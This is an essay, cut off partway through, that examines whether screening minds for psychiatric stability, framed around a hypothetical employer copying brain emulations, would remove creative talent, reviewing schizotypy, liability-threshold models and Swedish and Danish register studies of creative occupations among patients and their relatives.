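# Creativity, schizotypy and mood disorders: what selecting stable minds might remove

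## What it means to select stable minds, and why creativity might be lost

Some mental illnesses run in families, and some of the talent for producing new ideas may too. Several studies have found that healthy close relatives of people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder hold artistic and academic jobs more often than other people do. If inventiveness and the risk of mental illness tend to occur together, a rule that excludes minds at risk may also exclude some unusually inventive ones.

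Suppose an employer can scan one person's brain, run the scan on a computer as a working mind, and copy that mind a million times. Any weakness in that person would then be present in a million workers. To reduce this risk, the employer rejects every candidate with a family history of psychosis (hallucinations, fixed false beliefs and other breaks with reality) or bipolar disorder (an illness of extreme moods). The rejected candidates may be perfectly well. One of them might be the best inventor in the pool, but nobody would find out because the employer scans only the person it chooses.

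An *emulation* is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody can yet make one of a human being. The *template* is the scanned mind from which a firm makes its working copies. Each copy starts with the template's memories and habits of thought, and only its later experience is its own. A firm that hires a thousand people gets a thousand different histories, so if it passes over one eccentric, it will probably hire another by accident. If it makes a thousand copies of one template instead, every copy starts without whatever the template lacks. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) expects the most productive emulations to be, among other things, non-neurotic.

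### The illnesses, and the risk of them

Schizophrenia is the best-known psychotic illness. People with it may have delusions, hear or see things that are not there, feel that an outside force controls their thoughts, speak in a jumbled way, or lose the capacity for pleasure and social contact. It affects about 1 in 233 adults and most often begins in late adolescence or the twenties, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Schizophrenia* (2025). Many patients also have lasting trouble with memory, attention and problem-solving, which is one reason not to expect the illness itself to help people create.

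Bipolar disorder occurs in episodes. During mania, a person has an extremely high mood and a lot of energy, sleeps little, talks fast, jumps from idea to idea and takes reckless risks. They may also have grandiose false beliefs, so psychosis can occur here too. *Hypomania* has similar but milder symptoms and disrupts ordinary life less. According to WHO's *Bipolar disorder* (2025), people with type I have had at least one manic episode, while people with type II have had hypomania and at least one depressive episode but never mania. About 1 person in 200 has one of the two types.

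*Schizotypy* is a set of traits in the general population that resemble mild features of schizophrenia. Psychologists usually divide it into three dimensions, described in *A primer on meta-awareness of mind wandering in schizotypy and schizophrenia*. Positive schizotypy covers magical beliefs, odd perceptions and suspicion. Negative schizotypy covers reduced speech and reduced interest in other people. Disorganised schizotypy covers disordered thought, speech and behaviour. Researchers don't fully agree on the number of dimensions, but these three have appeared across cultures, according to *The Relationships Between Multidimensional Schizotypy and Metacognitive Beliefs*. They can be measured with inexpensive questionnaires. A high score is not an illness, and *Psychosis and Schizophrenia-Spectrum Personality Disorders Require Early Detection on Different Symptom Dimensions* also distinguishes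 it from a high risk of schizophrenia.

Geneticists use the word *liability* for a person's underlying, continuous risk of a disorder, whether or not the disorder ever appears. *On the relationship between the heritability and the attributable fraction* gives Falconer's standard model as L = G + E, where L is liability, G is the sum of the person's genetic risks and E is the sum of the environmental ones. The disorder appears when L passes a fixed threshold.

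If liability follows a bell curve and 1 per cent of people eventually fall ill, the threshold for illness lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. Among the 5 per cent of people with the highest liability, one in five falls ill and the other four never do, although their liability is also far above normal. These healthy people matter most for the question about creativity. The *inverted U* hypothesis is that creativity rises with mild liability and falls once liability becomes severe, so that healthy people with some of the risk are more creative than patients and than people with hardly any risk.

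### Creativity on the job and creativity on a test

Psychologists commonly define creativity as the ability to produce solutions that are both original and effective. *Navigating the multiple dimensions of the creativity-mental disorder link* (Angeler, Smith and colleagues, 2023) uses the field's labels for levels of creativity, which range from "mini-c" and "little-c" to "Big-C". Everyday creativity, such as improvising a dinner or smoothing over a quarrel, is at the low end. Big-C is the work of eminent people. Professional creativity is in between, and covers the regular output of designers, novelists and physicists who are unknown to the public. An employer may therefore learn nothing about competent engineers from a finding about eminent poets.

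Researchers also differ in how they measure creativity. Some count achievements such as books, patents and prizes, or just having a job in a *creative occupation*, which usually means the arts or university research. Occupation is only a proxy for creativity. Other researchers give tests of *divergent thinking*, in which a person produces many varied answers to an open question, such as what one could do with a brick. The widely used Torrance tests have four scores, which *A meta-analysis and systematic review of creativity in schizophrenia* lists as fluency (how many answers), flexibility (how varied), originality (how rare) and elaboration (how detailed).

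Achievement takes more than such a test measures. Angeler and colleagues point out that a flash of insight often needs long, plodding development, and that the insight may come during hypomania and the development long after the episode has settled. Achievement also takes money, contacts and luck. A person with a high score could therefore accomplish nothing, while someone with a modest score could write several novels.

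### Reading the numbers

Most of the population evidence comes as *odds ratios*. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not, and the odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. These figures are invented for the purpose:

| Group | Creative occupation | Other occupation | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 healthy siblings of patients | 30 | 970 | 0.0309 |
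| 1,000 comparison people | 20 | 980 | 0.0204 |

The odds ratio is 0.0309 ÷ 0.0204, or about 1.52, where 1 would mean no difference. This is close to the ratio of the two rates (3 per cent to 2 per cent, or 1.5) because the outcome is rare. The difference between the two measures is larger for common outcomes. For example, rates of 60 per cent and 40 per cent also have a ratio of 1.5, but their odds ratio is 2.25.

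Two thousand people are also too few to settle the question. The 95 per cent confidence interval around this 1.52, meaning the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.85 to 2.69, which includes 1, or no difference. With ten times as many people and the same proportions, it would run from about 1.26 to 1.82. This is why national registers are such important evidence in this subject.

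The table gives the same odds ratio in either direction. The odds of being a sibling are 30 to 20 among people in creative work and 970 to 980 among everybody else, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.52 again. But a meta-analysis by Taylor, which *An Updated Evaluation of the Dichotomous Link Between Creativity and Mental Health* summarises, found different results in the two directions. When it pooled studies that started from creative people, it found more mood disorder among them than among others. When it pooled studies that started from people with mood disorders, it found them no more creative than healthy controls. Apart from chance, both findings cannot be true of the same population under the same measure, so the two sets of studies must have differed in whom they sampled or what they counted as creative. The positive association in fact appeared only where researchers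 measured accomplishment and behaviour. Like the studies that started from people with mood disorders, an employer who screens sorts people by risk and only later learns how creative they are.

Two further measures come from genetics. A *polygenic score* estimates a person's inherited tendency towards a disorder, but does not diagnose it. Each of many common genetic variants gets a small weight according to how strongly it is associated with the disorder in large samples, and the score is the sum of the weights for the variants the person carries. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a given population that genetic differences explain. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* estimates the heritability of bipolar disorder at roughly 60 to 80 per cent and attributes only 20 to 40 per cent of that to the variants found so far. Known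 variants therefore explain about 12 to 32 per cent of the differences in liability to the disorder, and a real score will explain less because its weights are imperfect estimates.

A *genetic correlation* measures, on a scale from -1 to 1, how far the genetic effects on two traits point in the same direction. *Familial Molecular Burden in Autism Spectrum Disorder* quotes a genetic correlation of about 0.70 between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Squaring this gives 0.49, so genetic liability to one illness would predict about half of the variation in genetic liability to the other. Screening against one illness therefore also partly screens against the other.

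### Five things that "stable" can mean

A *stability screen* is any rule that admits or rejects minds by their risk of psychosis, mood episodes or erratic behaviour. Such rules can select for different things. An employer might require that candidates have no diagnosis, or that they have a low liability to disorder, judged from their relatives or genes. A screen might also select for mood that stays even from week to week, or for low neuroticism, the personality trait of being prone to worry, gloom and other negative emotions. Someone with no interest in psychiatry might want only predictable behaviour, meaning the same response whenever the same situation recurs, as developers do when they train AI systems to be predictable.

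Selecting for one of these does not necessarily select for the others. The healthy identical twin of a patient with schizophrenia has no diagnosis but a high genetic liability. A withdrawn person high in negative schizotypy may have a very even mood because they feel little emotion. A habitual worrier with no family history of mental illness fails on neuroticism but may be very predictable at work. Someone with bipolar disorder who has been well on treatment for a decade fails the diagnostic rule but passes the rules about conduct.

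Asking candidates about their relatives is a crude way for an employer to screen for schizophrenia. Aarhus University's *Study challenges prejudice* reports on a Danish register study of more than three million people, in which 89 per cent of those diagnosed with schizophrenia had no close relative with the disorder. A family-history rule would have missed them. It would also mostly exclude healthy people, because 92 per cent of those with an affected parent, sibling or child never develop schizophrenia. If the inverted U is right, these healthy relatives are the people with the creative advantage. Asking only about a candidate's own diagnosis would not exclude them.

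A yes-or-no question about family history also groups together people with very different risks. *The impact of treating parental bipolar disorder and schizophrenia* cites another large Danish study, in which a child's risk of schizophrenia was 7 per cent with one affected parent and 27.3 per cent with two. For bipolar disorder, the risks were 4.4 and 24.9 per cent. Robinson, Ploner and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of family genetic risk scores and environmental factors*, instead used a graded index that pools diagnoses across several generations of a family. An employer with access to registers could calculate a similar index.

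An employer also cannot treat a genetic test as a more precise version of asking about family history. *Evaluating the role of common risk variation in the recurrence risk* compared schizophrenia patients with and without a family history and found no significant difference in their polygenic scores. Because the comparison covers only people who were already ill, it does not show that the two measures are unrelated among healthy candidates. Relatives in families with several cases had higher scores than the general population. But the two screens would reject different people, so the choice between them matters if only one kind of liability is associated with creative work.

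### The mad genius

The idea that genius borders on madness dates to antiquity, and for most of the twentieth century the evidence for it came largely from studies of eminent people. In 1931 Lange-Eichbaum surveyed more than 800 reputed geniuses and held that only a small minority were healthy. Juda (1949), in *The Relationship Between Highest Mental Capacity and Psychic Abnormalities*, studied 294 eminent people and their families and found much more psychosis in both groups than in the general population, but still concluded that psychosis damages creative ability. Ludwig (1992), in *Creative achievement and psychopathology*, studied 1,005 people whose biographies had been reviewed in one newspaper and found that patterns of disturbance varied by profession. Post (1994), in *Creativity and Psychopathology a Study of 291 World-Famous Men*, found that psychosis was probably rarer than expected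 but that depression and alcoholism were more common, strikingly so in writers. Ludwig and Post both relied on published biographies, which is a weakness because publishers favor dramatic lives and biographers who look for signs of torment usually find them.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case that a stability screen costs creativity needs five premises.

1. Creativity and liability go together in the population. Large samples that included healthy relatives, measured creative work well and found no excess would refute this.
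2. The link runs through a shared way of thinking or level of drive. Evidence that something else, such as family money or schooling, accounts for the whole excess would refute it.
3. The screen measures the liability in question. This fails if the people rejected and the people admitted turn out to have much the same liability.
4. Selection is strong enough to matter. A calculation in which the admitted minds are barely less creative than the full pool would refute this.
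5. Nothing else in the selection restores what is lost. An employer who also tested for originality, and ended up with templates as inventive as an unscreened search would have produced, would refute it.

The conclusion needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give only about a 33 per cent chance to all five being true.

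In *The mythconception of the mad genius*, the neuroscientist Dietrich (2014) makes the sharpest attack on the claim that creativity and liability to mental illness go together. Dietrich argues that mood disorders alone affect about a tenth of the population and genius is vastly rarer, so most creative people are not ill and most ill people are not geniuses. That is right, but it does not support Dietrich's further bet that the true link is extremely negative. An association depends on the difference between two rates, not on whether either rate is high. In the invented table above, the association is positive even though 97 per cent of the siblings have no creative job. Kaufman and Paul (2014), in *Creativity and schizophrenia spectrum disorders across the arts and sciences*, grant that mental illness is neither necessary nor sufficient for creativity but still treat the existence of a link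 as an open question, which seems better.

Another of Dietrich's objections is more serious. A well-known Swedish register study counted artists, writers and university scientists as creative and used accountants as the comparison group. Dietrich points out that this definition leaves out the engineers of Silicon Valley. If the excess reflects who takes up certain careers, it may be weak evidence about who has ideas.

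That objection also bears on the shared way of thinking. A correlation is enough for a screen to reduce the share of artists among the people it admits, even without a causal link. But the correlation might exist because some families tolerate both odd relatives and risky careers. In that case, the employer would lose people who would have become painters without losing any of the capacity for invention that a template needs.

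*Leveraging the “mad genius” debate* (Carson, 2014) gives the most developed account of what the capacity might be. In Carson's model of shared vulnerability, some inherited traits can lead to either illness or creativity, depending on the person's other traits. These inherited traits are cognitive disinhibition (a weaker filter on what reaches awareness), a strong response to novelty, unusual connections between brain areas, and changeable mood. Carson and colleagues found that a weak filter together with very high IQ predicted exceptional creative achievement. They proposed that the weak filter lets in more material and that intelligence keeps the person from being overwhelmed by it.

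If they are right, selecting very intelligent candidates may not make up for what the stability screen removes, which is the usual reassurance about the fifth premise. On Carson's account, intelligence makes a weak filter an asset, so the screen would remove the most creativity among the cleverest candidates, the ones an employer choosing a single template wants. Testing for originality directly is a more promising remedy, provided that the test predicts achievement and enough original people pass the screen.

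## Creative work among people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder and their relatives

Population registers let researchers start with patients, find their relatives and look up the occupations of both groups. An employer screening for stability would similarly start with risk.

In *Genetic association of giftedness and creativity with schizophrenia* (1970), Karlsson searched a listing of prominent people in Iceland for 486 men born between 1851 and 1940 who had relatives with schizophrenia. These men were listed more often than other Icelanders. They were also more often successful in specifically creative work, although that result rested on few men. Within one large family, some branches had a lot of both schizophrenia and giftedness, and others had little of either. A later Icelandic study, *Mental abilities of male relatives of psychotic patients* (2001), used archive and library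 records and found that healthy relatives did unusually well at school and in mathematics, and more often wrote fiction or poetry.

Prominence itself runs in families, which weakens the evidence from Karlsson's list. A man with a famous uncle can become notable more easily, whatever genes they share. For better evidence, researchers needed many more families and an outcome less exclusive than fame.

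### The Swedish registers

Every Swedish citizen has a personal identification number, so researchers can link hospital records to family records and census forms for the whole country. Kyaga, Lichtenstein and colleagues (2011), in *Creativity and mental disorder*, used these numbers to find everyone who was hospitalized between 1973 and 2003 for schizophrenia (54,042 people), bipolar disorder (29,644) or depression without mania (217,771). They counted anyone with more than one of these diagnoses under schizophrenia if the person had it, and otherwise under bipolar disorder.

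The researchers compared each patient with ten randomly chosen people of the same sex and birth year. On the day the patient first entered hospital, these controls had to be alive and living in Sweden, and could not have been hospitalized for the disorder. For example, a woman born in 1940 and first hospitalized with mania in 1975 would be compared with ten women born in 1940. Her healthy brother, born in 1943, would have ten controls of his own, all men born in 1943. This matching accounts for differences in careers between men and women and between generations, but not for differences between families in money, schooling or taste.

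The researchers took occupations from the compulsory censuses of 1960, 1970, 1980 and 1990. They classed university teachers, visual artists, photographers, designers, display artists, performers, musicians and writers as creative. University teachers made up a little under a third of this group in 1990. People counted as creative if they reported such a job in any one census, even decades before their illness. For example, a man who called himself a photographer in 1960 and entered hospital in 1985 counted as a creative patient. The researchers also tracked accountants and auditors, whose work they considered conventional.

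People with bipolar disorder held creative jobs more often than their controls did, with an odds ratio of 1.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.22 to 1.48). People with schizophrenia did not differ from their controls in creative jobs overall (odds ratio 0.98), but they had lower odds of being university teachers (0.63) and higher odds of working in the visual arts (1.30).

Healthy relatives of people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder had higher odds of doing creative work. The odds ratio was 1.36 for siblings of people with schizophrenia and 1.55 for their parents. The figures for bipolar disorder were similar, at 1.33 for siblings and 1.44 for parents. People with depression and their siblings both had an odds ratio of 0.94, so mental illness in general does not explain the higher odds in the other two groups.

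"Healthy" here means that the relative had no hospital stay for any of the three diagnoses. The register had no data on people treated only as outpatients, so some of these relatives may have had depression or hypomania without being hospitalized. An employer who interviewed candidates carefully would probably reject a few of them because of their own symptoms.

The excess is also small in absolute terms. Kyaga and colleagues' 2011 figures imply that about 23 in 1,000 siblings of people with schizophrenia had a creative profession. With an odds ratio of 1.36, the figure for controls would be about 17 in 1,000.

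### The larger study, and a smaller result for patients

In *Mental illness, suicide and creativity* (2013), Kyaga, Landén and colleagues repeated their 2011 study with 1,173,763 patients and more diagnoses. They extended the hospital records to 2009, added some specialist outpatient visits from 2001 onwards, and took occupations from two more censuses and a newer employment register. The table gives the odds ratios for holding a creative profession in both studies.

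| Relation to the patient | Schizophrenia, 2011 | Schizophrenia, 2013 | Bipolar disorder, 2011 | Bipolar disorder, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 1.08 |
| Parent | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| Sibling | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Child | 1.07 | 0.92 | 1.15 | 1.11 |

In the second study, bipolar patients are barely more likely than their controls to do creative work, and people with schizophrenia are clearly less likely. Patients' parents and siblings are still more likely to do it. The study only partly replicates the first, since most of its patients with schizophrenia must have been in the first one too. But the number of bipolar patients more than doubled, from 29,644 to 68,915, so the fall in their ratio from 1.35 to 1.08 needs an explanation.

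If the original bipolar patients had kept their odds ratio of 1.35, the newly added patients would have had to average about 0.88 to bring the combined ratio down to 1.08. Many of the added patients were probably outpatients, who tend to be less ill than people in hospital. The inverted-U hypothesis predicts that milder cases will be more creative, but these patients were apparently less so. This counts against the hypothesis but doesn't refute it. The added patients were also diagnosed later, perhaps under looser standards, and the occupational data had changed as well.

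A difference in method could help explain the smaller figures for relatives. The 2011 study required relatives to be free of all three diagnoses, while the 2013 study excluded only those with the particular disorder under study. A "healthy" sibling of a bipolar patient could therefore have schizophrenia or severe depression, and people with those illnesses are less likely to hold creative jobs.

The longer list of diagnoses suggests that the results are not simply due to families with artists and academics in them seeing more psychiatrists, which should produce an excess for nearly every diagnosis. Siblings of people with depression had a ratio of 0.98, with anxiety disorders 0.91, and with alcohol abuse 0.75. Apart from schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and the closely related schizoaffective disorder, only autism (1.39) and anorexia nervosa (1.21) showed a clear excess among siblings. Educated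 parents may be especially likely to get a child assessed for autism or anorexia, but this is harder to argue about schizophrenia, which tends to bring people to hospital whoever their parents are.

### Patients with no recorded occupation

Both studies excluded anyone whose occupation was missing, which removed many patients. In the 2011 study, the censuses had no usable occupation for 55 per cent of people with schizophrenia, against 20 per cent of their controls. For bipolar disorder, the shares were 25 and 18 per cent. The odds ratio of 0.98 for schizophrenia therefore compares the minority of patients who had a recorded occupation with the large majority of controls who had one.

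Assuming that nobody with a missing occupation had a creative job gives a rough limit on how much the missing data could matter. The assumption is too harsh, since some people merely filled in the form badly. Under it, each odds ratio is multiplied by roughly the share of patients with a recorded occupation divided by the same share among controls. For schizophrenia in 2011, 0.98 × 45/80 gives 0.55. In the 2013 study, 47 per cent of patients with schizophrenia and 12 per cent of their controls had no recorded occupation, so the odds ratio drops from 0.75 to 0.45. The bipolar odds ratio for 2013 drops from 1.08 to 0.99, which removes the slight advantage.

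Kyaga and colleagues (2011) argued that the bias might run the other way. Patients' siblings had creative professions more often when the patient's occupation was missing (2.57 per cent) than when it was known (1.95 per cent). The patients left out therefore came from more creative families, and omitting them may have understated the talent among people with schizophrenia. This is a fair point about talent, but the calculation above is about jobs. It also doesn't apply to bipolar disorder, because in the 2013 data bipolar patients' siblings had creative professions less often when the patient's occupation was missing (2.5 per cent) than when it was known (3.1 per cent).

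In 2013, occupations were missing for 7 per cent of the siblings of people with schizophrenia and 5 per cent of their controls. For siblings of people with bipolar disorder, the figures were 9 and 7 per cent. The same harsh assumption lowers the siblings' odds ratios only slightly, from 1.26 to 1.23 for schizophrenia and from 1.20 to 1.17 for bipolar disorder. This is a good reason to trust the figures for relatives more than those for patients.

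Another reason is that illness keeps people out of every kind of work. Sletved, Ziersen and colleagues (2021), in *Socio-economic functioning in patients with bipolar disorder and their unaffected siblings*, followed 19,955 Danes with bipolar disorder. When they first came to a psychiatric hospital with the diagnosis, 42 per cent were unemployed, compared with 12 per cent of controls. Over up to 23 years of follow-up, their odds of having a job were about one eighth of normal. A low rate of creative employment among patients mostly reflects this, and is very weak evidence of what they might have thought of if they had been well.

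### Genes or upbringing

Patra and Balhara (2012), in a letter also titled *Creativity and mental disorder*, objected that education, opportunity and family commitments all affect which jobs people take, including relatives of people with mental illness. Kyaga, Lichtenstein and colleagues (2012), in their *Authors' reply*, answered that they had addressed the bias from illness by studying healthy relatives, in whom the association was stronger than in the patients. Studying healthy relatives avoids the damage that illness does, but it does not remove the influence of family. A healthy sister grew up in the same house as her ill brother, with the same books and the same parental views on careers such as acting.

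One of Kyaga and colleagues' (2011) two arguments for a genetic explanation was that the excess shrinks as kinship becomes more distant. Parents, siblings and children share on average half of their genes with the patient; uncles, aunts, nephews, nieces and half-siblings share a quarter; first cousins share an eighth. Cousins had odds ratios of 1.00 for schizophrenia and 1.06 for bipolar disorder, both compatible with no excess.

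The decline is less regular than this suggests. Uncles and aunts still had odds ratios of 1.25 for schizophrenia and 1.22 for bipolar disorder, and nephews and nieces of people with bipolar disorder had 1.27. Half-siblings share as many genes with the patient, but their odds ratios were 1.05 and 1.00. Parents of people with schizophrenia had an odds ratio of 1.55 and children had 1.07, with confidence intervals that don't overlap, although both groups share half of their genes with the patient. Something besides the number of shared genes must explain this difference. Children who grow up with a parent who has schizophrenia might well get less schooling, while most parents had started their careers before their child fell ill.

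Even if the link with creative work weakened steadily from close to more distant relatives, that would not show that genes cause it. Siblings usually share a home and cousins usually don't, so an effect of upbringing would weaken too.

The other argument relies on half-siblings to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Children mostly stay with their mother after a divorce (91 per cent of them, in the figures the researchers cite), so half-siblings with the same mother have usually shared a home as well as a womb, while those with the same father have often lived apart. Both kinds share a quarter of their genes. If upbringing produces the excess, it should be larger among half-siblings with the same mother.

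The association with creative work was slightly larger for maternal half-siblings than for paternal ones. The odds ratios were 1.26 and 1.08 for schizophrenia, and 1.21 and 1.03 for bipolar disorder. None of these differs reliably from 1, and the differences between maternal and paternal half-siblings could easily be due to chance. Kyaga and colleagues took the lack of a significant difference as a hint in favour of genes, while granting that the comparison had low statistical power. The power is so low that the result is barely evidence for genes. If the two schizophrenia estimates are treated as independent, the ratio of the maternal to the paternal one could plausibly be anything from about 0.8 to 1.8, and the upper end would be a very large effect of upbringing.

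### Intelligence and other good jobs

Higher intelligence does not seem to explain the creative work in these families. Sweden tested the intelligence of nearly all men at conscription, at age 18 or 19, on a scale from 1 to 9 with an average of 5. Men in creative professions averaged 6.40, and university teachers 7.52. But healthy first-degree relatives of people with schizophrenia averaged 4.74, slightly below the 5.09 average for first-degree relatives of people without any of the diagnoses. Relatives of bipolar patients also averaged 5.09.

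Adjusting for IQ did not remove the excess. Among men with test results, the odds ratio rose from 1.41 to 1.50 for siblings of people with schizophrenia and fell from 1.51 to 1.50 for siblings of people with bipolar disorder. The adjusted figures are the relevant ones for an employer who already tests intelligence. Among men with equal scores, those who had a sibling with either disorder had about one and a half times the odds of a creative career.

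For the patients themselves, the adjustment raised the figure from 0.79 to 1.11 for schizophrenia and from 1.35 to 1.51 for bipolar disorder. These figures are harder to interpret because some men may already have been ill when they took the test, which may have lowered their scores. The adjustment would then compare them with men who were less able than they had been before they became ill.

The study included accountants to check whether relatives of the mentally ill do well in professional jobs of all sorts. Accountants scored 6.38 on the conscription test, about the same as people in creative work, so they are a better comparison than they might seem. Bipolar patients and their close relatives were generally as likely as others to be accountants, and people with schizophrenia and their close relatives were generally less likely. When the study came out, Discover's *Mental illness and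 creativity revisited* described this as reassuring but called for better data on family background. It also pointed out that bipolar patients were no more likely to hold creative jobs than their healthy relatives were. One would expect that if the cause was a cultured home, but also if inherited risk helps and illness then takes away part of the benefit.

That comparison covered only one profession, and a wider one gave more mixed results. Kyaga, Lichtenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Bipolar disorder and leadership*, found that healthy siblings of people with "pure" bipolar disorder (patients with no other psychiatric condition) were over-represented in executive jobs. Karolinska Institutet's *Familial link between leadership and bipolar disorder* gives their excess in political decision-making roles as about 85 per cent. But the executive excess was no longer significant after adjustment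 for IQ and did not appear among siblings of bipolar patients in general, whereas the creative excess appeared in that larger group and remained after the IQ adjustment. Some of these families may have a general advantage, but it does not fully explain the siblings' excess in creative jobs.

### Writers, and drifting into art

Authors are the exception to the poor results for patients in the larger study. Kyaga and colleagues (2013) used the censuses to identify authors and found odds ratios of 2.09 for schizophrenia and 2.21 for bipolar disorder. Authors also had more depression (1.54), anxiety disorders (1.38), alcohol abuse (1.47) and drug abuse (1.53), and they died by suicide more often (1.49). The Swedish census term, *författare*, refers mainly to people known for literary writing, so the category probably leaves out most people who write for a living in an office. The group is also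 small, and the confidence interval for schizophrenia is wide (1.35 to 3.23).

Kyaga and colleagues raise a possible explanation for this that doesn't depend on creativity. People who repeatedly lose jobs because of their illness may end up self-employed, and someone who works alone at home can put "author" or "artist" on a census form without anyone's approval. More people whom other employers had turned away would then end up in the arts. The researchers reply that this can't account for scientific posts, which people generally reach only by passing a series of professional "gates".

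The reply is correct, but it doesn't help the case for patients. In the 2013 study, people with schizophrenia had 0.49 times the normal odds of holding a university post, and people with bipolar disorder had 0.90 times. Bipolar patients were overrepresented only in artistic jobs (1.21), where drift is possible. The reply works well for relatives. Siblings of people with schizophrenia had 1.31 times the normal odds of holding a university post, and siblings of bipolar patients had 1.30 times, both higher than their figures for the arts. The siblings did not have the patient's illness to push them out of ordinary employment, and those in university posts had passed the selection for them.

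The results for relatives who became authors are less consistent. Siblings of people with schizophrenia were more often authors (1.87), and drift into the occupation through illness is unlikely to explain this. Siblings of people with bipolar disorder showed no clear difference (1.09), but the interval of 0.64 to 1.86 is wide enough to include a substantial decrease or increase.

### Denmark, and the parents' money

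The economists Biasi, Dahl and Moser (2024) ran a similar comparison in Denmark. In *The role of bipolar disorder and family wealth in choosing creative occupations*, they studied 2,524,325 people born between 1946 and 1975, of whom 18,729 had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder or mania, in or out of hospital. For each year from 1995 to 2015, they recorded whether each person with any earnings held a creative job. They then compared people with bipolar disorder to the rest of the population, adjusting for sex, birth cohort and calendar year.

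About 14.7 in 1,000 Danish workers were in creative jobs. Among those with bipolar disorder, the figure was about 11.8, or 20 per cent lower. They were 39 per cent less likely to be academics and 23 per cent less likely to be architects, but 50 per cent more likely to be musicians or composers (about 9 people in 10,000 instead of 6). Compared with other people, they were especially likely to be clerks, librarians or waiters, and they were very rarely managers.

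The comparison only includes people with earnings, so the 20 per cent shortfall doesn't count the many who had no job. The Danish data also give little support to the idea of a general drift into self-employment. In an earlier paper by the same economists, *Career Effects of Mental Health* (2018), Danes with bipolar disorder were 18 per cent less likely than others to be self-employed, though some may still have drifted into music.

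Danes with bipolar disorder were 15 per cent less likely to be writers, while Swedes with the disorder had twice the usual odds. Much of this apparent contradiction probably comes from how occupations were classified. The codes that Biasi and colleagues count as writing also cover journalists and, from 2010, people in advertising and public relations. The people they count as writers outnumber musicians by six to one. Bipolar disorder could easily be common among novelists and rare among people who work in marketing.

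Healthy siblings of Danes with bipolar disorder were 11 per cent more likely than the general population to work in creative jobs, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 19 per cent. The excess was largest among visual artists (35 per cent) and architects (28 per cent). There was no excess among academics, although in Sweden the excess among siblings of bipolar patients had been largest in university posts. The excess appears in both countries but in different occupations, which is a problem for anyone hoping to find scientists among these siblings.

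Biasi and colleagues then considered whether family wealth could explain the link. Rich parents can pay for art school and support a child through the lean years afterwards. They can also pay for another child to see a good psychiatrist, who diagnoses a disorder that would have been missed in a poorer family. Creative people would then be more likely to have a sibling with a diagnosis, even if the two had no trait in common. Wealth certainly matters for creative careers, as 2.9 per cent of people whose parents were in the wealthiest tenth had creative jobs, compared with 0.4 per cent of those from the poorest tenth.

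To test whether wealth explained the link, the economists ranked everyone by their parents' financial assets and repeated the comparison, adjusting for whether the parents were above or below the median. If wealth explained the siblings' excess, the adjustment should have reduced it. The excess grew slightly, from 1.56 to 1.70 extra creative workers per 1,000. The economists conclude that wealth accounts for at most 8 per cent of the link, but that is the size of the change, and because the excess grew, wealth explains none of it in these data. The patients' shortfall changed by about 6 per cent.

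The test has weaknesses. The second comparison covers only the 71 per cent of people whom the registers could link to their parents, so part of the change may come from the different sample. Splitting families into two halves is crude, although finer divisions gave the same result. Biasi and colleagues also suggest that wealth amplifies an inherited advantage, because the siblings' excess appears among rich families and not among poor ones. However, the difference in the wealthiest group is 3.0 per cent against 2.9 per cent, which is too small to rely on.

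More importantly, parents pass on more than money, and children tend to follow them into a line of work. In Sweden the parents of patients were themselves more often artists and academics. The siblings' excess might be partly due to growing up with a mother who painted or a father who taught at a university, but that would not explain the parents' own excess. These families also do not look generally privileged. Sletved and colleagues found that siblings of Danes with bipolar disorder were slightly less educated than their controls (54 against 58 per cent had more than 14 years of education) and slightly more often unemployed. Even so, more people from such families were in creative work.

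### Whom a screen would turn away

In Denmark, about 12 of every 1,000 workers with bipolar disorder have creative jobs, compared with about 16 of every 1,000 of their healthy siblings and about 15 of every 1,000 people in the working population. These figures suggest that an employer who used a rule against diagnosis to replace 1,000 workers with bipolar disorder with ordinary workers would gain about three people in creative jobs. Using a rule against family history to replace 1,000 healthy siblings would lose one or two, and replacing 1,000 Swedish siblings of people with schizophrenia would lose about six. Most of the creative excess is thus among relatives who are well. The exceptions are musicians in Denmark and literary authors in Sweden, among whom patients themselves are overrepresented, so a rule against diagnosis would lose some creative workers too.

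## Psychiatric risk among artists, academics and other professions

To find what share of a creative group, such as a studio's designers, a stability screen would reject, researchers have to start with creative people and count illness in them and in their families. Studies that start with patients can't provide this figure. They show that a patient's healthy sibling is a little more likely than average to have a creative job, which could be true even if nearly all designers would pass the screen.

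### Art students in Sweden

In *Artistic creativity and risk for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and unipolar depression* (2018), MacCabe, Sariaslan and colleagues linked education records to hospital records for 4,454,763 people born in Sweden who were aged 20 to 64 at the end of 2009. They counted people as ill if a hospital had diagnosed them with any of the three disorders since 1973. They counted anyone with several diagnoses only once, under the diagnosis that came first in the order of priority used in Kyaga's study.

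The researchers used a completed course in an artistic subject at university or upper secondary school as their marker of creativity. This marker includes people whom occupational records can miss, because psychosis often begins before a person has had time to build a career. A painter who falls ill at 25 and never works again would not appear in a census as an artist, but would still have the art degree. The patients' average age at first hospital stay was between 32 and 36, several years after most people finish university.

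The researchers defined artistic study in two ways. The broad definition included most art and media courses and covered 194,039 people, or 4.4 per cent of the population. The narrow definition included visual arts, music, dance, theatre, film, radio and television production, and fashion design, and covered 50,288 people, or 1.1 per cent.

The study's best-known results are odds ratios of 1.90 for schizophrenia (95 per cent confidence interval 1.69 to 2.12), 1.62 for bipolar disorder (1.50 to 1.75) and 1.39 for depression (1.34 to 1.44). MacCabe and colleagues give these in their abstract without naming the definition or the statistical model. They almost certainly used the narrow definition, because the association with schizophrenia was only borderline significant under the broad one, and an interval starting at 1.69 is well above 1. The odds ratios compare art students with the general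 population, so they don't come from the separate analysis of siblings. They could come from either of the two remaining models. One adjusts for sex and year of birth, and the other, which produced somewhat larger odds ratios, also adjusts for highest level of education.

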